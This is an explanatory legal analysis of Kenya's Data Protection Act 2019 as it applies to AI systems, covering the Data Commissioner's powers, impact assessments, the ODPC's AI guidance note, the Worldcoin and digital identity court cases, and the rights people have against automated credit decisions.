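# Kenya's Data Protection Act 2019 and the Data Commissioner's role in governing AI

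## The Act, the Data Commissioner and Kenya's other rules on AI

The Data Protection Act 2019 is Kenya's general law on the use of information about people, or personal data. It sets rules for the companies and public bodies that handle this data, gives rights to the people the data describes, and creates a regulator, the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (the Office, or ODPC). The Act applies to many AI systems because they learn from personal data or produce judgements about particular people, although it never mentions "artificial intelligence".

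Parliament passed the Act to give effect to Article 31(c) and (d) of the Constitution of 2010, which sets out the right to privacy. Paragraph (c) forbids anyone to demand or reveal information about a person's family or private affairs unnecessarily, and paragraph (d) protects private communications. The Act (Kenya Law, *Data Protection Act*, 2019) came into force on 25 November 2019 and is now Chapter 411C of the Laws of Kenya. The first Data Commissioner, who heads the Office, did not take up the post until November 2020. Kenya Law's *The Data Protection (General) Regulations* (2022) contains the detailed rules on how to carry out the Act's duties. These regulations date from 2021, took effect on 14 January 2022 and are legally binding.

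### The basic terms

A lender might use a phone app to decide who gets a small loan. The app reads the applicant's mobile-money messages, contact list and location, and a model turns them into a score. All of this is personal data, which the Act defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The applicant is a data subject, and so is every friend whose name and number are in the contact list, even though they didn't ask for a loan.

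The lender is the data controller, because it decides why and how to process the data. A scoring firm that runs the model on the lender's behalf is a data processor. Under section 42, a processor that processes data outside the controller's instructions counts as a controller for that use. A scoring firm that trained its own commercial model on borrowers' files without the lender's instruction would therefore take on a controller's duties.

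Processing means any operation on personal data, from collection to destruction. It covers training a model on borrowers' records and running the model on a new applicant. The scoring is also profiling, which is automated processing that evaluates or predicts aspects of a person. The statutory definition lists behaviour, location and movements among those aspects but not income or creditworthiness. This probably matters little, since a repayment score predicts behaviour. If the app then refuses the loan with no human involved, the refusal is a solely automated decision, and section 35 gives the applicant certain rights against it.

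The Act classes some personal data as sensitive and requires a stronger justification for using it. This covers health, race, belief, genetic and biometric data, as well as property details, marital status and family details, including the names of a person's children, parents and spouse. A loan form that asks for the applicant's land title or spouse's name therefore collects sensitive personal data, which a lender might easily overlook.

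### Whom the Act covers and whom it leaves out

Section 4 of the Act applies to controllers and processors that are established or ordinarily resident in Kenya and process personal data while in Kenya. It also applies to those not established there if they process the data of people located in Kenya, regardless of those people's citizenship. The Act therefore binds a lender in Singapore that scores a borrower in Kisumu, and a foreign chatbot company that stores what people in Nairobi type. It does not bind the Singapore lender when it scores a Kenyan living in Dubai.

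Section 51 exempts several kinds of processing from the Act. One is purely personal or household use, so a person who sorts family photographs with face-recognition software has no duties under it. Disclosure required by a written law or a court order is also exempt. The exemption with the largest consequences for AI covers processing "necessary for national security or public interest", and the General Regulations define both terms broadly.

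Regulation 54 treats any processing by a national security organ "in furtherance of their mandate" as processing for national security. The Constitution counts the police among these organs, along with the defence forces and the intelligence service. Section 51 limits the exemption to processing that is "necessary", but regulation 54 omits that word. The regulation also requires anyone who wants the exemption to apply to the Cabinet Secretary, the minister responsible for information and communications technology, who issues a certificate and may later revoke it. It is open to argument whether a security organ also needs a certificate or is exempt automatically. The Data Commissioner has no part in the decision in either case.

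The public-interest exemption is even looser. Regulations 55 to 57 divide it into "permitted general situations" and "permitted health situations". The general ones include preventing a serious threat to life or health, finding a missing person, pursuing a legal claim and taking "appropriate action in relation to suspected unlawful activity or serious misconduct". The list is open-ended, and nothing in it confines the exemption to public bodies. A private lender could argue that the exemption covers its model for detecting fraud by loan applicants. The health situations include collecting health information to provide a health service and using health data for research. Medical AI is ordinarily used for the same purposes, though regulation 57 attaches several conditions to disclosing a patient's data.

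Under section 51(1), every exempt body must still follow the principles of lawful processing, minimal collection, data quality and security. Police who ran a face-recognition system under the exemption would have to collect no more data than they needed and keep it accurate and secure. But they could be exempt from telling people about the collection, from the written risk assessment that the Act requires before high-risk processing, and from the rules on solely automated decisions. It is less clear how anyone would enforce the remaining duties, because the exemption is from "the provisions of this Act", which include the Office's enforcement powers.

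Outside security, state bodies that use AI must follow the Act unless their system fits one of the permitted situations. The rule covers, for example, a tax authority that uses a model to pick returns for audit or a ministry that scores households for welfare. The Act also applies to civil registration bodies, but regulation 3 exempts them from the General Regulations and places them under separate regulations.

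The Act does not cover AI that uses no personal data. A model that forecasts rainfall, or finds disease in photographs of maize leaves, can make errors that cause farmers heavy losses, but those errors fall outside the Data Commissioner's remit. The same is true of a model that a company trains on anonymised records, from which nobody can identify the data subject. If the company replaces names with codes but keeps the key, the Act classes this as pseudonymisation, and the records remain personal data.

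### The Office and its independence

Section 8 of the Act requires the Office to enforce the law, keep a public register of controllers and processors, investigate complaints, and inspect public and private bodies. The Office must also research developments in the processing of personal data and ensure that they pose no significant risk to privacy, a function particularly relevant to AI. Section 9 gives the main powers to the Data Commissioner, who can open an investigation without a complaint, summon witnesses, demand explanations and impose administrative fines. Section 74 adds a power to issue guidelines, which is the natural basis for the Office's AI guidance note of July 2026. These sections don't give the Commissioner power to license AI systems, but the Commissioner can regulate a system through the personal data it processes.

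The Public Service Commission, which recruits for the state, runs the search for a Data Commissioner. It must publish the names of applicants, interview the shortlist in an open process and send the President three names in order of merit. The President nominates one, and section 6 does not oblige him to choose the top name. He can appoint the nominee only with the National Assembly's approval. The Commissioner serves a single six-year term and can be removed on five grounds: infirmity, breach of the Constitution's chapter on integrity, bankruptcy, incompetence and gross misconduct. Anyone may complain to the Public Service Commission on these grounds. If it finds a case to answer, it investigates, hears the Commissioner's defence and makes a recommendation to the Cabinet Secretary.

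Several provisions of the Act favour the view that the office is independent. Section 8(3) directs the Commissioner to act independently, and the single term means the Commissioner has no reappointment to seek from the government. Parliament votes on the appointment, the Commissioner can be removed only on listed grounds, and section 17 shields the Commissioner and staff from personal liability for what they do in good faith. Anyone against whom the Commissioner acts can appeal to the High Court, so the check on the decisions themselves is judicial.

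The case against the Office's independence rests on the Cabinet Secretary's powers. The Office sends its annual estimates and annual report to the Cabinet Secretary, who tables them in the National Assembly. The Cabinet Secretary also makes the regulations under the Act, must be consulted on the Office's internal directorates, and issues the security exemptions. The procedure for removing the Data Commissioner ends with the Cabinet Secretary and involves no tribunal. Members of Kenya's constitutional commissions have better protection. Under Article 251 of the Constitution, a petition for their removal goes to the National Assembly, and a tribunal must investigate before the President can dismiss them.

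The Commissioner is therefore freer in deciding complaints than in running the Office, though this does not prove that a minister has interfered in a case. The difference matters most when the AI system under scrutiny belongs to the government. The minister who handles the Office's budget also heads the ministry that promotes AI in Kenya.

### Kassait's six years

Immaculate Kassait, the first Data Commissioner, came from the electoral commission, where her posts included director of voter education and partnerships, according to Capital FM's *Kenya: PSC Begins Search for New Data Protection Commissioner* (2026). She started with fewer than ten employees, many on loan from other agencies, in rooms that the telecommunications regulator provided. The Office had registered 7,223 data handlers by 2024 and more than 15,000 by early 2026, when it also reported 9,061 complaints, according to Wakoba's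 *ODPC Immaculate Kassait Exits After Six Years* (2026). Its best-known case concerned Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scanned Kenyans' irises and later deleted the scans under a court order.

The Office has registered far more organisations than it has checked. Wakoba reports that by 2024 the Office had reviewed 138 impact assessments and carried out 58 audits and inspections. Even if each audit or inspection covered a different registered organisation, fewer than one in a hundred had been audited or inspected. Registration shows that an organisation has declared itself to the Office, but it is poor evidence of what the organisation's software does with data.

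In an interview on leaving office, Kassait said she was proudest of getting Kenyans to talk about data protection (allAfrica, *Kenya: Kassait - Making Data Protection a National Conversation Was My Key Achievement*, 2026). She recalled that when the Office first wrote to institutions, some replied by asking who it was.

Her main worry about AI was that organisations collect information for one purpose and later use it to train a model. "Did they tell the data subject that the data will be repurposed?" she asked. Regulation 6 of the General Regulations already addresses part of this by requiring an organisation to seek fresh consent if the new purpose is not compatible with the original one. A borrower who handed over bank messages to get a loan has not obviously agreed to help train a product for sale to other lenders. Such reuse is hard to discover because the borrower never sees the training.

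Kassait also worried about dependence on foreign infrastructure, arguing in the same remarks, which Capital FM reported and allAfrica republished, that a country without its own platforms and cloud services negotiates with international technology companies from a weak position. Section 50 of the Act offers a partial remedy. It allows the Cabinet Secretary to order that certain kinds of processing take place only on servers in Kenya, for reasons of the state's strategic interests or the protection of revenue. But such an order can work only if Kenya has the servers, and the power to make it belongs to the Cabinet Secretary rather than the Data Commissioner.

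She also listed unfinished business, above all ratifying the Malabo Convention, the African Union's treaty on cybersecurity and personal data. Kenya has yet to ratify it, even though Regulation 42 treats a foreign country's ratification as sufficient evidence that personal data will be safe there.

### Her successor

President William Ruto nominated Lydia Chelagat Sitienei as Data Commissioner on 9 November 2026. Ngugi (2026) reports in *Lydia Chelagat Nominated as Kenya’s Data Commissioner to Succeed Immaculate Kassait* that 152 people applied and 13 were shortlisted. Sitienei, whose names the press gives in varying order, had been director of legal services at the Communications Authority, the telecommunications regulator that once housed the Office. According to Ngugi, commentators doubt whether the Office has the staff, budget and authority for its work.

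Sitienei's stated priorities so far have been enforcement and privacy in public life. Kihaki, in *Data Commissioner nominee pledges tougher privacy enforcement, proposes camera-free church zones*, reports that she promised stricter enforcement and public awareness campaigns. She also told a National Assembly committee that people do not give up their right to privacy by attending a church service, and suggested camera-free areas and limiting live broadcasts to clergy and worshippers who have consented. allAfrica's *Kenya: Data Commissioner Nominee Proposes Camera-Free Zones in Churches* (2026) reports no comments from her on AI. Her reasoning could still apply to it, because if attending a service is not consent to being broadcast, it is hard to see how it could be consent to a face-recognition database built from the footage.

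On 2 December, Capital FM's *Kenya: Parliament Approves Lydia Sitieinei's Appointment As Data Commissioner* (2026) reported Parliament's approval, which was the last legislative step. The President must still make the formal appointment, and section 15 of the Act requires an oath of office, which Sitienei does not appear to have taken by 5 December 2026. The interval has some legal importance because the Act gives the power to issue notices and fines to the Data Commissioner and does not provide for a deputy or an acting Commissioner.

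### The strategy, the policy and the Bill

Kenya also has policy documents on AI. In March 2025 the ministry responsible for communications and the digital economy launched the Kenya National AI Strategy 2025–2030, a development plan whose pillars are digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation, supported by governance, skills, investment and ethics. A policy on AI and emerging technologies followed in July 2026. Such documents can guide budgets and legislation, but they do not by themselves create offences or fines, and a person wronged by an AI system cannot bring a claim under them.

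The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026 proposes a statute specific to AI, but it binds nobody until Parliament passes it and the President assents. For now, someone rejected by a loan app must rely mainly on the Act, which imposes duties on the lender that the Data Commissioner can enforce.

The case for a separate AI law rests on what the Act does not cover. Rainfall and crop models fall outside it, and so does a good deal of security work. The Act also places no duty on a company that builds credit-scoring software and sells it to lenders but never handles borrowers' data, even if the software is badly made. Such a company is neither a controller nor a processor, so the lender answers for a model that it may be unable to inspect. An AI law could put duties directly on the developer, and could cover both whether a system works and whether its use of data is lawful.

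The objection to this is that the Bill's mandates would overlap with the Office's. Nearly all the AI systems that worry people most, those used in credit, hiring, health care and policing, run on personal data. The Office can already demand a risk assessment of these systems, audit them, hear complaints about them and write guidelines for a whole sector. If a second authority had similar tasks, a lender might have to file two assessments of one model, and a rejected applicant might not know where to complain. The second authority would also compete for money and specialists with the Office, whose own resources are in question.

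The objection is a strong argument against giving a new body the same powers the Office already has over decisions about individuals. It is a weak argument against rules for developers or for AI that doesn't use personal data, because the Office has no mandate there to duplicate. Section 10 of the Act also offers a way to divide work between regulators, since it lets the Data Commissioner delegate powers to another regulator established by an Act of Parliament.

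## What must be done before an AI system is used

Training a model on personal data counts as processing, so an organisation's duties under the Act begin well before launch. For example, a lender that trains a scoring model on old loan files in October and launches its app in March must meet most of the conditions below before training starts.

### Registration and the lawful basis

Section 18 of the Act requires data controllers and data processors to register with the Data Commissioner, who sets thresholds that exempt some organisations. The applicant describes the data, the purposes, the people concerned, and the risks and safeguards. It must also report later changes, so a lender that adopts a scoring model after registering may need to amend its entry. The Commissioner must issue a certificate to anyone who meets the registration requirements.

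The controller also needs a lawful basis. Section 30, in Kenya Law's text of the Act, allows processing if the data subject consents or if it is necessary for purposes that include a contract with the data subject, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's vital interests, a public task and research. It also allows processing that is necessary for the "legitimate interests" of the controller or a recipient of the data, unless the harm to the data subject makes the processing unwarranted. A controller that processes data without any of the grounds in section 30 commits an offence.

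A loan app can probably rely on the contract ground for the applicant's income records, since the lender needs them to decide. That ground is harder to apply to the friends in the applicant's contact list, who have not asked the lender for anything. Consent may not help either. Under regulation 4 of the General Regulations, consent is not free if it is a non-negotiable part of the terms, if refusing it brings a detriment, or if one agreement covers several purposes. A lender that rejects everyone who withholds their contacts would struggle to show that consent was free. Regulation 5 also requires a controller that doesn't rely on consent to choose a single basis before it starts, so it can't rely on the contract and then switch to legitimate interests if that fails.

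Section 45 allows sensitive personal data to be processed on narrower grounds than other personal data, such as for a legal claim or because the person has plainly made the data public. Consent is not on the list, but it is probably sufficient in some cases, because section 49 requires it before sensitive data is processed abroad. In addition, only a health care provider, someone acting under its responsibility, or a person bound by professional secrecy may process health data. A start-up that wants to train a diagnostic model on hospital records has to fit within one of those roles.

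### Reusing data for training

Kassait's worry about reusing data for training falls under section 25, which forbids further processing that is incompatible with the original purpose. The Act has no test of compatibility. A lender that uses its own repayment records to improve its own scoring probably stays close enough to the original purpose to avoid the fresh consent that regulation 6 otherwise requires.

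Section 37 may be stricter still. It forbids using personal data for commercial purposes without express consent or authority in a written law, and regulation 14 defines those purposes as advancing "commercial or economic interests". Read literally, this would require express consent for almost everything a business does with personal data, and businesses could rarely rely on the other grounds in section 30. But the detailed rules that follow regulation 14 deal only with direct marketing, which suggests that the restriction was meant to be narrower. Until a court settles the question, a company that trains a model for sale is safer getting express consent.

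### The impact assessment

Section 31 requires a written impact assessment before any processing that is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Regulation 49, in Kenya Law's text of the General Regulations, lists the operations that count as high-risk:

- automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that use profiling, algorithms or sensitive data
- large-scale use of data for a new purpose
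- processing of biometric or genetic data
- a change in existing processing that may raise the risk
- processing of sensitive data, or of data about children or vulnerable groups
- combining datasets from different sources that were processed for different purposes
- large-scale processing of personal data
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of a public area
- innovative use of new technology
- processing that prevents people from exercising a right

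A loan app could meet half of these criteria. The entry on new technology alone would cover most AI systems, and the regulations don't specify when a technology stops being new.

The assessment must describe the processing and its purposes, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to data subjects, and set out measures against those risks. The lender in the example would have to explain why it needs the contact list as well as repayment history. It would also have to consider how often the model might reject people who would have repaid, and whether those errors fall mostly on one group. A template in the General Regulations includes a question on whether the organisation could achieve the same outcome without personal data.

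Section 31(5) requires the organisation to submit the report sixty days before the processing starts. For a launch on 1 March 2027, the report is due by 31 December 2026. If the lender will train the model on borrowers' files before the launch, the report is due sixty days before training starts.

The Commissioner may recommend changes or advise in writing that the plan would break the law. If the organisation receives no communication within sixty days of submitting the report, regulation 52(3) treats the report as approved and allows the processing to start. The count usually leaves out the day of submission, so the sixtieth day after 31 December is 1 March, and a reply that day would still be in time. A lender that files on 31 December, plans to launch on 1 March and relies on automatic approval would need to file a day earlier or launch on 2 March. The regulation refers to "any communication",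 so even a letter asking for more time might prevent automatic approval.

Treating the Office's silence as approval protects businesses from a slow regulator, which is fair given how few assessments the Office has reviewed. But it also allows a high-risk system to start with an "approved" assessment that nobody at the Office has read. Such approval probably gives a business little protection in a later dispute, because the Act itself does not mention approval, and the Commissioner can still audit compliance with the assessment report and issue an enforcement notice for a breach of any provision of the Act.

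### Vendors and transfers abroad

Most lenders will buy a model or rent one through a cloud service. If the vendor processes data on the lender's behalf, section 42 requires a written contract that binds the vendor to the lender's instructions. Regulation 24 requires further terms, including confidentiality, security, the lender's right to audit, and the deletion or return of all data at the end. The vendor also needs the lender's permission to use a subcontractor, which matters for AI services because the company that sells a scoring tool often runs it on another company's model.

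If the data leaves Kenya, the lender also needs a ground for the transfer. The four grounds in regulation 40 are appropriate safeguards, a decision by the Commissioner that the destination protects data adequately, necessity, and the data subject's consent. For appropriate safeguards, section 48 of the Act refers to giving the Commissioner proof, whereas regulation 41 lets the exporter assess the safeguards itself and produce its records on request. Since a regulation cannot relax the Act, a careful exporter would send the proof.

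Section 49 allows sensitive data to be transferred out of Kenya only with the person's consent and confirmation of safeguards. A loan app that sends applicants' marital status to a server in Ireland therefore needs their consent to the transfer, even if the contract justifies the scoring. Regulation 26 requires organisations that process personal data for some public purposes, including elections, basic education, and primary and secondary health care, to do so in Kenya or keep a working copy there. A school therefore can't rely on an AI tutor that holds its pupils' records only overseas.

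These rules assume that the Kenyan party can bargain. Regulation 48 suggests a contract that gives the exporter "unlimited access" to check the recipient's systems, which a small lender is unlikely to get from a global cloud company.

### The AI guidance note

ODPC's *Guidance Note on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies these duties to AI. It is best treated as a draft because it has no commencement date and its table of contents shows an error message instead of the foreword's page number, although it is dated July 2026 and not marked as a draft. PPC Land, an advertising trade news site, describes it as a draft. Mwanaspoti's *Regulator now plans tighter data shields on offshore AI platforms* also reports a draft guidance note on cross-border AI tools, probably the same document. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, records a consultation from 1 to 17 August 2026 on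 the Office's companion draft about emerging technologies.

Even if finalised, the guidance note would not have the same legal force as the Act, and the Act does not make it an offence to breach a guideline. The note still matters in practice because the Data Commissioner's office, which wrote it, also decides complaints. Its advice on impact assessments has the strongest legal basis, since section 31(6) directs the Commissioner to issue guidelines on them.

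The note divides the life of an AI system into seven stages: design, data collection, training, testing, deployment, operation and decommissioning. At the design stage, for instance, the organisation should work out whether the system needs personal data. During operation, it should watch for bias and declining accuracy. A replacement system starts again from the design stage.

The ODPC lists seven high-risk uses: credit scoring, health diagnostics, biometric recognition, employment, education, generative AI platforms and law enforcement. For each, it expects organisations to carry out an impact assessment, involve a data protection officer, have people review automated decisions and audit the algorithm regularly. The audits go beyond the Act, which lets the Commissioner conduct audits but does not require organisations to audit their own models.

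A separate table sorts twelve examples by whether they need an assessment. Eight always need one, including recruitment screening, payment fraud detection and the recommendation engines of consumer platforms. Three need one unless the organisation documents that the risk is low: an internal spam filter, a translation tool with anonymised inputs, and a chatbot that takes no personal data. The last example, industrial maintenance software that uses no personal data, does not need one.

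The Office's position is that public availability is not a lawful basis for using scraped data to train AI. This follows from the Act, because section 28 lets a company collect data from a source other than the data subject if the data subject deliberately made it public, but the company still needs a ground under section 30. The note does not address a harder problem, which is that regulation 6 requires anyone who collects data indirectly to inform the data subject within fourteen days. A company that scrapes millions of posts has no obvious way to do so.

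For generative AI, the ODPC recommends that organisations document the lawful basis for all training data, test whether the system reproduces personal data, and reduce false statements about real people. People who appear in its outputs should have a way to seek correction or deletion. When someone is entitled to erasure, the organisation must remove their data from the training set. If it can't remove the data from the trained model, it should record why and adopt other safeguards. This is technically realistic, but neither section 40 nor regulation 12 has an exception for technical difficulty. If personal data can be recovered from a model's parameters, the developer may be in breach even after following these recommendations.

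The note departs from the law in other places too. Its high-risk list describes a data protection officer, the person who advises an organisation on compliance, as "mandatory" for health diagnostics and biometric recognition. Section 24 provides only that an organisation "may" appoint one, and the note repeats this elsewhere. It is hard to read "may" as "must", because the section covers processing by any public or private body, so every shop with a customer list would need an officer. The Office still seems to lean towards a duty, although only Parliament can change the wording of the Act. ODPC's *Draft Guidance Notes* (2026) records that the Office put out a separate draft on these officers for comment until 15 May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Data Protection Commissioner opened consultation on draft Guidance Note* reports that the draft would set out when an appointment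 is required.

The conflict over the impact assessment is more dangerous for a business. Under the note's checklist, organisations keep the assessment "for inspection by the Office", but section 31(5) requires them to submit it. Section 31(5) does not limit this duty to cases where the assessment indicates a high risk and the organisation must consult the Commissioner, a limit that would have made the two consistent. The lifecycle also conflicts with the Act because the assessment is completed at the testing stage, after training, even though training on personal data can itself be high-risk processing. Where reuse for training is incompatible with the original purpose, the note allows organisations to rely on "fresh legal authority", but regulation 6 requires fresh consent.

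An organisation loses little by appointing a data protection officer it did not need. Where the guidance note is less strict than the law, following the note is not a defence under the Act, though the Commissioner might consider it when setting a fine.

### Worldcoin

Worldcoin's operators scanned people's irises and faces with a device called the Orb. Kenyans who signed up received cryptocurrency tokens worth about 7,000 shillings, or 50 US dollars. The American and German arms of Tools for Humanity, the main companies behind the project, described its first phase to the Office as a field test or "machine learning" phase. Kenya Law's *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025) contains the Office's own account of events, which reflects poorly on the Office.

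The Office discovered in March 2022 that the American company was collecting Kenyans' biometric data and sending it abroad. The company's lawyers submitted an impact assessment on 17 June. On 23 June the Office objected to its legal grounds and told the company to restrict processing for sixty days or until it gave a clear lawful basis. The company paused Orb sign-ups but refused to block its app. On 14 September the lawyers said their clients would go ahead with processing sensitive data. The German company's registration certificate is dated 15 September, and the Office registered the American company in April 2023.

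On 30 May 2023 the Office ordered both companies to stop collecting sensitive data, but Orb sign-ups were under way in July. The Office issued a public caution on 28 July, opened an investigation on 2 August and cancelled the registration certificates on 5 September. In the Office's defence, registration does not involve checking whether processing is lawful. But it had known of the problem for well over a year, and in that time it relied on letters when it could have served an enforcement notice.

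Katiba Institute, which brings constitutional cases, and four other groups went to the High Court in August 2023. Justice Roselyne Aburili ruled on 5 May 2025 that the Worldcoin companies and their Kenyan agent had broken the Act and violated the constitutional right to privacy. They had begun collecting data without registering and without a valid legal basis. The judge also found that they had failed to conduct an impact assessment. The companies had submitted one, but the Office had judged it inadequate, and the court's orders treat an inadequate assessment like a missing one.

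The judge held that consent was not free, specific or informed. The tokens pressured poor people to agree, the disclosures were vague, and the operators sometimes accepted the terms on users' behalf. The ruling is a warning to AI companies that pay Kenyans for face images or voice recordings, but it does not establish that every payment for data invalidates consent, because several faults were present together.

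Two parts of the judge's reasoning are open to question. The judge treated the email of 14 September 2022 as defiance of the June directive, but the directive's sixty days had run out on 22 August. The May 2023 order had no such time limit and better supports the finding. The judge also read section 48 as banning transfers unless the Commissioner has found the destination adequate, but the section allows transfers on several other grounds. The companies had shown no evidence that they met the transfer requirements, so the result might well have been the same.

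The court quashed the decision to collect the data and prohibited further collection without an adequate assessment or with consent induced by cryptocurrency. It also ordered the companies to erase the data within seven days under the Commissioner's supervision. Confirmation of the deletion came only in January 2026, about eight months after the deadline. Katiba Institute welcomed the confirmation and praised the Office for ensuring compliance. The order covered the biometric data and did not mention any model the companies had trained on it.

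### The digital identity cases

The courts had already applied the same duty to the state. In 2020 the High Court held that the government should not process data for its national identity system, Huduma Namba, until the Act was operational and a regulatory framework was in place. The government later began issuing cards. Lawyers Hub's *Data Privacy Day 2022* (2022) reports that in 2021 Justice Jairus Ngaah quashed the decision to issue them because the state had not carried out an impact assessment, and ordered it to do one. The General Regulations were not yet in force, so the ruling rested on section 31 alone. The ruling still matters because those regulations exempt civil registration bodies, which therefore cannot treat the Data Commissioner's silence as approval but are still bound by section 31.

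The government dropped Huduma Namba and introduced a new scheme, Maisha Namba, in 2023. Katiba Institute again argued that the state had skipped the assessment, and the High Court suspended the roll-out that December. It lifted the suspension in February 2024, and the government resumed issuing cards.

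## Automated decisions and how a person can challenge them

A person rejected by an automated system gets little help from an impact assessment and would rely instead on section 35 of the Act, which covers fully automated decisions, and regulation 22 of the General Regulations, which adds duties for whoever runs the system.

### The right and its exceptions

Subsection (1), in Kenya Law's text of the Act, gives everyone a right to be free from decisions "based solely on automated processing" if these have legal effects for them or significantly affect them. Such processing includes profiling. Cancelling a driving licence has a legal effect, while refusing a loan usually doesn't but can still affect the applicant significantly. The Act sets no threshold for significance, so a lender might argue that refusing someone 500 shillings doesn't count. ODPC's AI guidance note leaves little room for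 that argument, because it lists credit among the decisions that significantly affect people, along with employment, insurance, housing, health care, education and public services.

Under subsection (2), the right does not apply if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the controller. It also does not apply if a law authorises the decision and sets out suitable safeguards, or if the decision is based on the person's consent. These exceptions could cover many automated decisions, since loans and insurance policies are contracts and public bodies act under statutes.

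Subsection (3) requires a controller that makes a solely automated decision to tell the person so in writing, as soon as reasonably practicable. The person may then ask the controller to reconsider the decision or to make a new one that is not based solely on automated processing. Under subsection (4), the controller must consider the request and any relevant information that comes with it, comply with the request, and tell the person in writing what steps it took and what the outcome was. A controller that carries out the review has complied, even if it upholds its original decision.

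Under the Act, the person may make this request "after a reasonable period" from receiving the notice. The drafters probably meant "within", since the literal wording makes people wait for no obvious purpose.

### A refused loan

If a loan app refuses a request for 20,000 shillings after eleven seconds, that is good evidence that its model decided alone, because no clerk could have read the file in that time.

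The position is less clear if a clerk clicks "decline" on the model's recommendation, as the clerk does for hundreds of applicants a day. Regulation 22, in Kenya Law's text of the General Regulations, covers only decisions made "without any human involvement". Read literally, it would not cover a decision that a clerk confirmed with one click. Section 35 of the Act is harder to avoid, because a decision can be based solely on a score even if a person clicked the button. The regulation's definition applies only to that regulation and could not narrow the Act in any case. The applicant would probably keep the right to notice and review, but might lose the regulation's right to an explanation.

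The guidance note requires "meaningful" human involvement. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC) also expects organisations to set standards for a reviewer's authority, competence and access to information. Review by a clerk who can't overrule an automated score would presumably not count as meaningful. A court might well accept that reading, but neither section 35 of the Act nor the regulation's definition of an automated decision contains the word "meaningful".

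If the model did decide alone, the lender will probably rely on the contract exception. That exception concerns a decision made by a machine alone, so the lender should have to show why no person could take part, not just that it had to assess applicants. An app that offers small loans within minutes can reasonably argue that staff could not review every application at that speed, but a bank that spends two weeks on a mortgage application cannot. According to the guidance note, contract as a lawful basis does not cover AI processing that a business merely finds convenient. "Necessary" probably has the same meaning in section 35.

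The exception for automated decisions necessary for entering into a contract should cover refusals as well as approvals. An applicant might argue that a refusal can't be necessary because no contract follows, but that reading would limit the exception to approvals, which applicants rarely want to challenge.

Consent is a weaker fallback for the lender. Regulation 4 requires the lender to mention automated decision-making when it asks for consent, and consent is hardly free if refusing it means losing the loan. The applicant can also withdraw consent at any time, although under section 32 any processing done before the withdrawal remains lawful.

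Even if an exception applies, the lender must still notify the applicant and, on request, review the decision. The exceptions in subsection (2) apply only to subsection (1), and subsection (3) covers any solely automated decision with the required effect. *A review of the adequacy of Kenya's and South Africa's data protection* (Genga, 2025) disagrees, saying that the applicant will not receive notice where an exception applies. On that reading, only people whose rights the lender had already breached would receive notice, because where no exception applies, the applicant has a right not to face the decision at all. Subsection (1) could be a right that people have to invoke through subsection (3), which would support Genga's reading. But Parliament could easily have extended the exceptions to subsection (3) and did not, and regulation 22 repeats the duty to inform without any exceptions.

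An applicant who asks the lender to reconsider a decision may not get a human review, because section 35 does not require a person to do it. The lender could run the same file through the same model and report the same result. Asking instead for a new decision that is not based solely on automated processing would oblige the lender to involve a person. Regulation 22 supports this by requiring the controller to ensure that people can "obtain human intervention and express their point of view". The guidance note adds that the reviewer must have the authority to reverse the decision.

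### Getting an explanation and correcting the data

A review is of limited use to someone who doesn't know what counted against them. Regulation 22 requires the controller to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to explain the significance and likely consequences of the processing. It does not specify whether a general description is enough. For example, a lender could tell every applicant that it analyses mobile-money history, or tell one applicant that two late repayments in June lowered their score. The ODPC expects lenders to give the main factors behind an adverse score on request. This is a fair reading of "meaningful", since a general description gives the applicant nothing to dispute.

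The guidance note is less reliable on the source of the duty. It says that section 29 requires organisations to explain the logic of automated processing when they collect data. Section 29 does list what people must be told, including the purpose, the recipients and their rights under section 26, but not the logic. The mistake matters because section 29 applies whenever an organisation collects personal data, whereas regulation 22 applies only to decisions without human involvement. If an employer's recruiters choose from a shortlist ranked by software, the employer must explain the ranking under the note's reading, but the regulation probably doesn't require it. The note's checklist also extends human review to systems that "significantly contribute" to decisions, which is sensible practice but goes beyond section 35.

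The note's summary of section 35 also omits all three exceptions, so a lender that read only the summary would think the law bans fully automated loan decisions. Yet in the note's example, a compliant digital lender tells applicants that they can seek human review of "an adverse automated decision", which implies that such decisions are allowed.

The General Regulations set fixed time limits for requests about data. Section 35 sets none for reviewing a decision.

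| What the person is owed | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Access to personal data | 7 days |
| Correction of personal data | 14 days |
| Restriction of processing | 14 days |
| Response to an erasure request | 14 days |
| Notice of a solely automated decision | As soon as reasonably practicable |
| Review of that decision | A reasonable period |

An applicant can use the fixed time limits to prepare for the review. Access is free and covers both the score and the data behind it, because the score also relates to an identifiable person. If the file shows an unpaid loan that belongs to someone with a similar name, the applicant can demand a correction and then ask for a new decision based on the corrected record. A lender that refuses the correction must give written reasons within seven days.

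The score itself is harder to correct, because a prediction that someone would have defaulted is almost impossible to disprove when the lender never made the loan.

The applicant could also object that the lender should not have used some of the data. In one example, ODPC treats a lender's collection of contact lists and social media activity as a breach of data minimisation, because the lender doesn't need them to judge creditworthiness. But in a case study in the same note, ODPC does not object to a lender scoring people on "social metadata".

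### Discrimination

Regulation 22 requires controllers to use appropriate statistical procedures, prevent errors, and process data in a way that "eliminates discriminatory effects and bias". No lender can meet this standard literally, because every model that predicts repayment is sometimes wrong, and the errors are rarely spread evenly across groups of borrowers.

Suppose a model sorts loan applicants from two counties into an upper band, where 90 percent would repay, and a lower band, where 50 percent would. These rates are the same in both counties, and the lender approves only the upper band. In County A, 80 of every 100 applicants are in the upper band, but in County B only 40 are. The lender therefore refuses about 12 percent of the people in County A who would have repaid and about 45 percent of those in County B, so an applicant who would repay is almost four times as likely to be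 refused in County B. The lender could narrow the gap by approving some people in County B's lower band, but it would then be treating applicants with the same score differently. The regulation does not say whether lenders must treat equal scores equally or refuse equal shares of the people who would repay. A lender that has measured such gaps and can justify its choice will be in a much better position than one that has not measured them.

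The example is plausible for an app that reads location. Genga points out that a postal code can stand in for ethnicity where particular ethnic groups live in particular areas.

Genga's main concern is disability. Software can infer a visual impairment from someone's use of a screen reader, and an insurer could use that inference to raise a premium or deny cover. A recruitment model that learns from biased hiring decisions may repeat the bias. Genga argues that the Act offers limited protection because its list of sensitive personal data omits disability. The list includes health, but a person who was born blind may be healthy, and information about disability often comes from employers, social services or assistive devices. Genga also finds no duty to explain an automated decision, and argues that transparency duties should cover partly automated decisions too.

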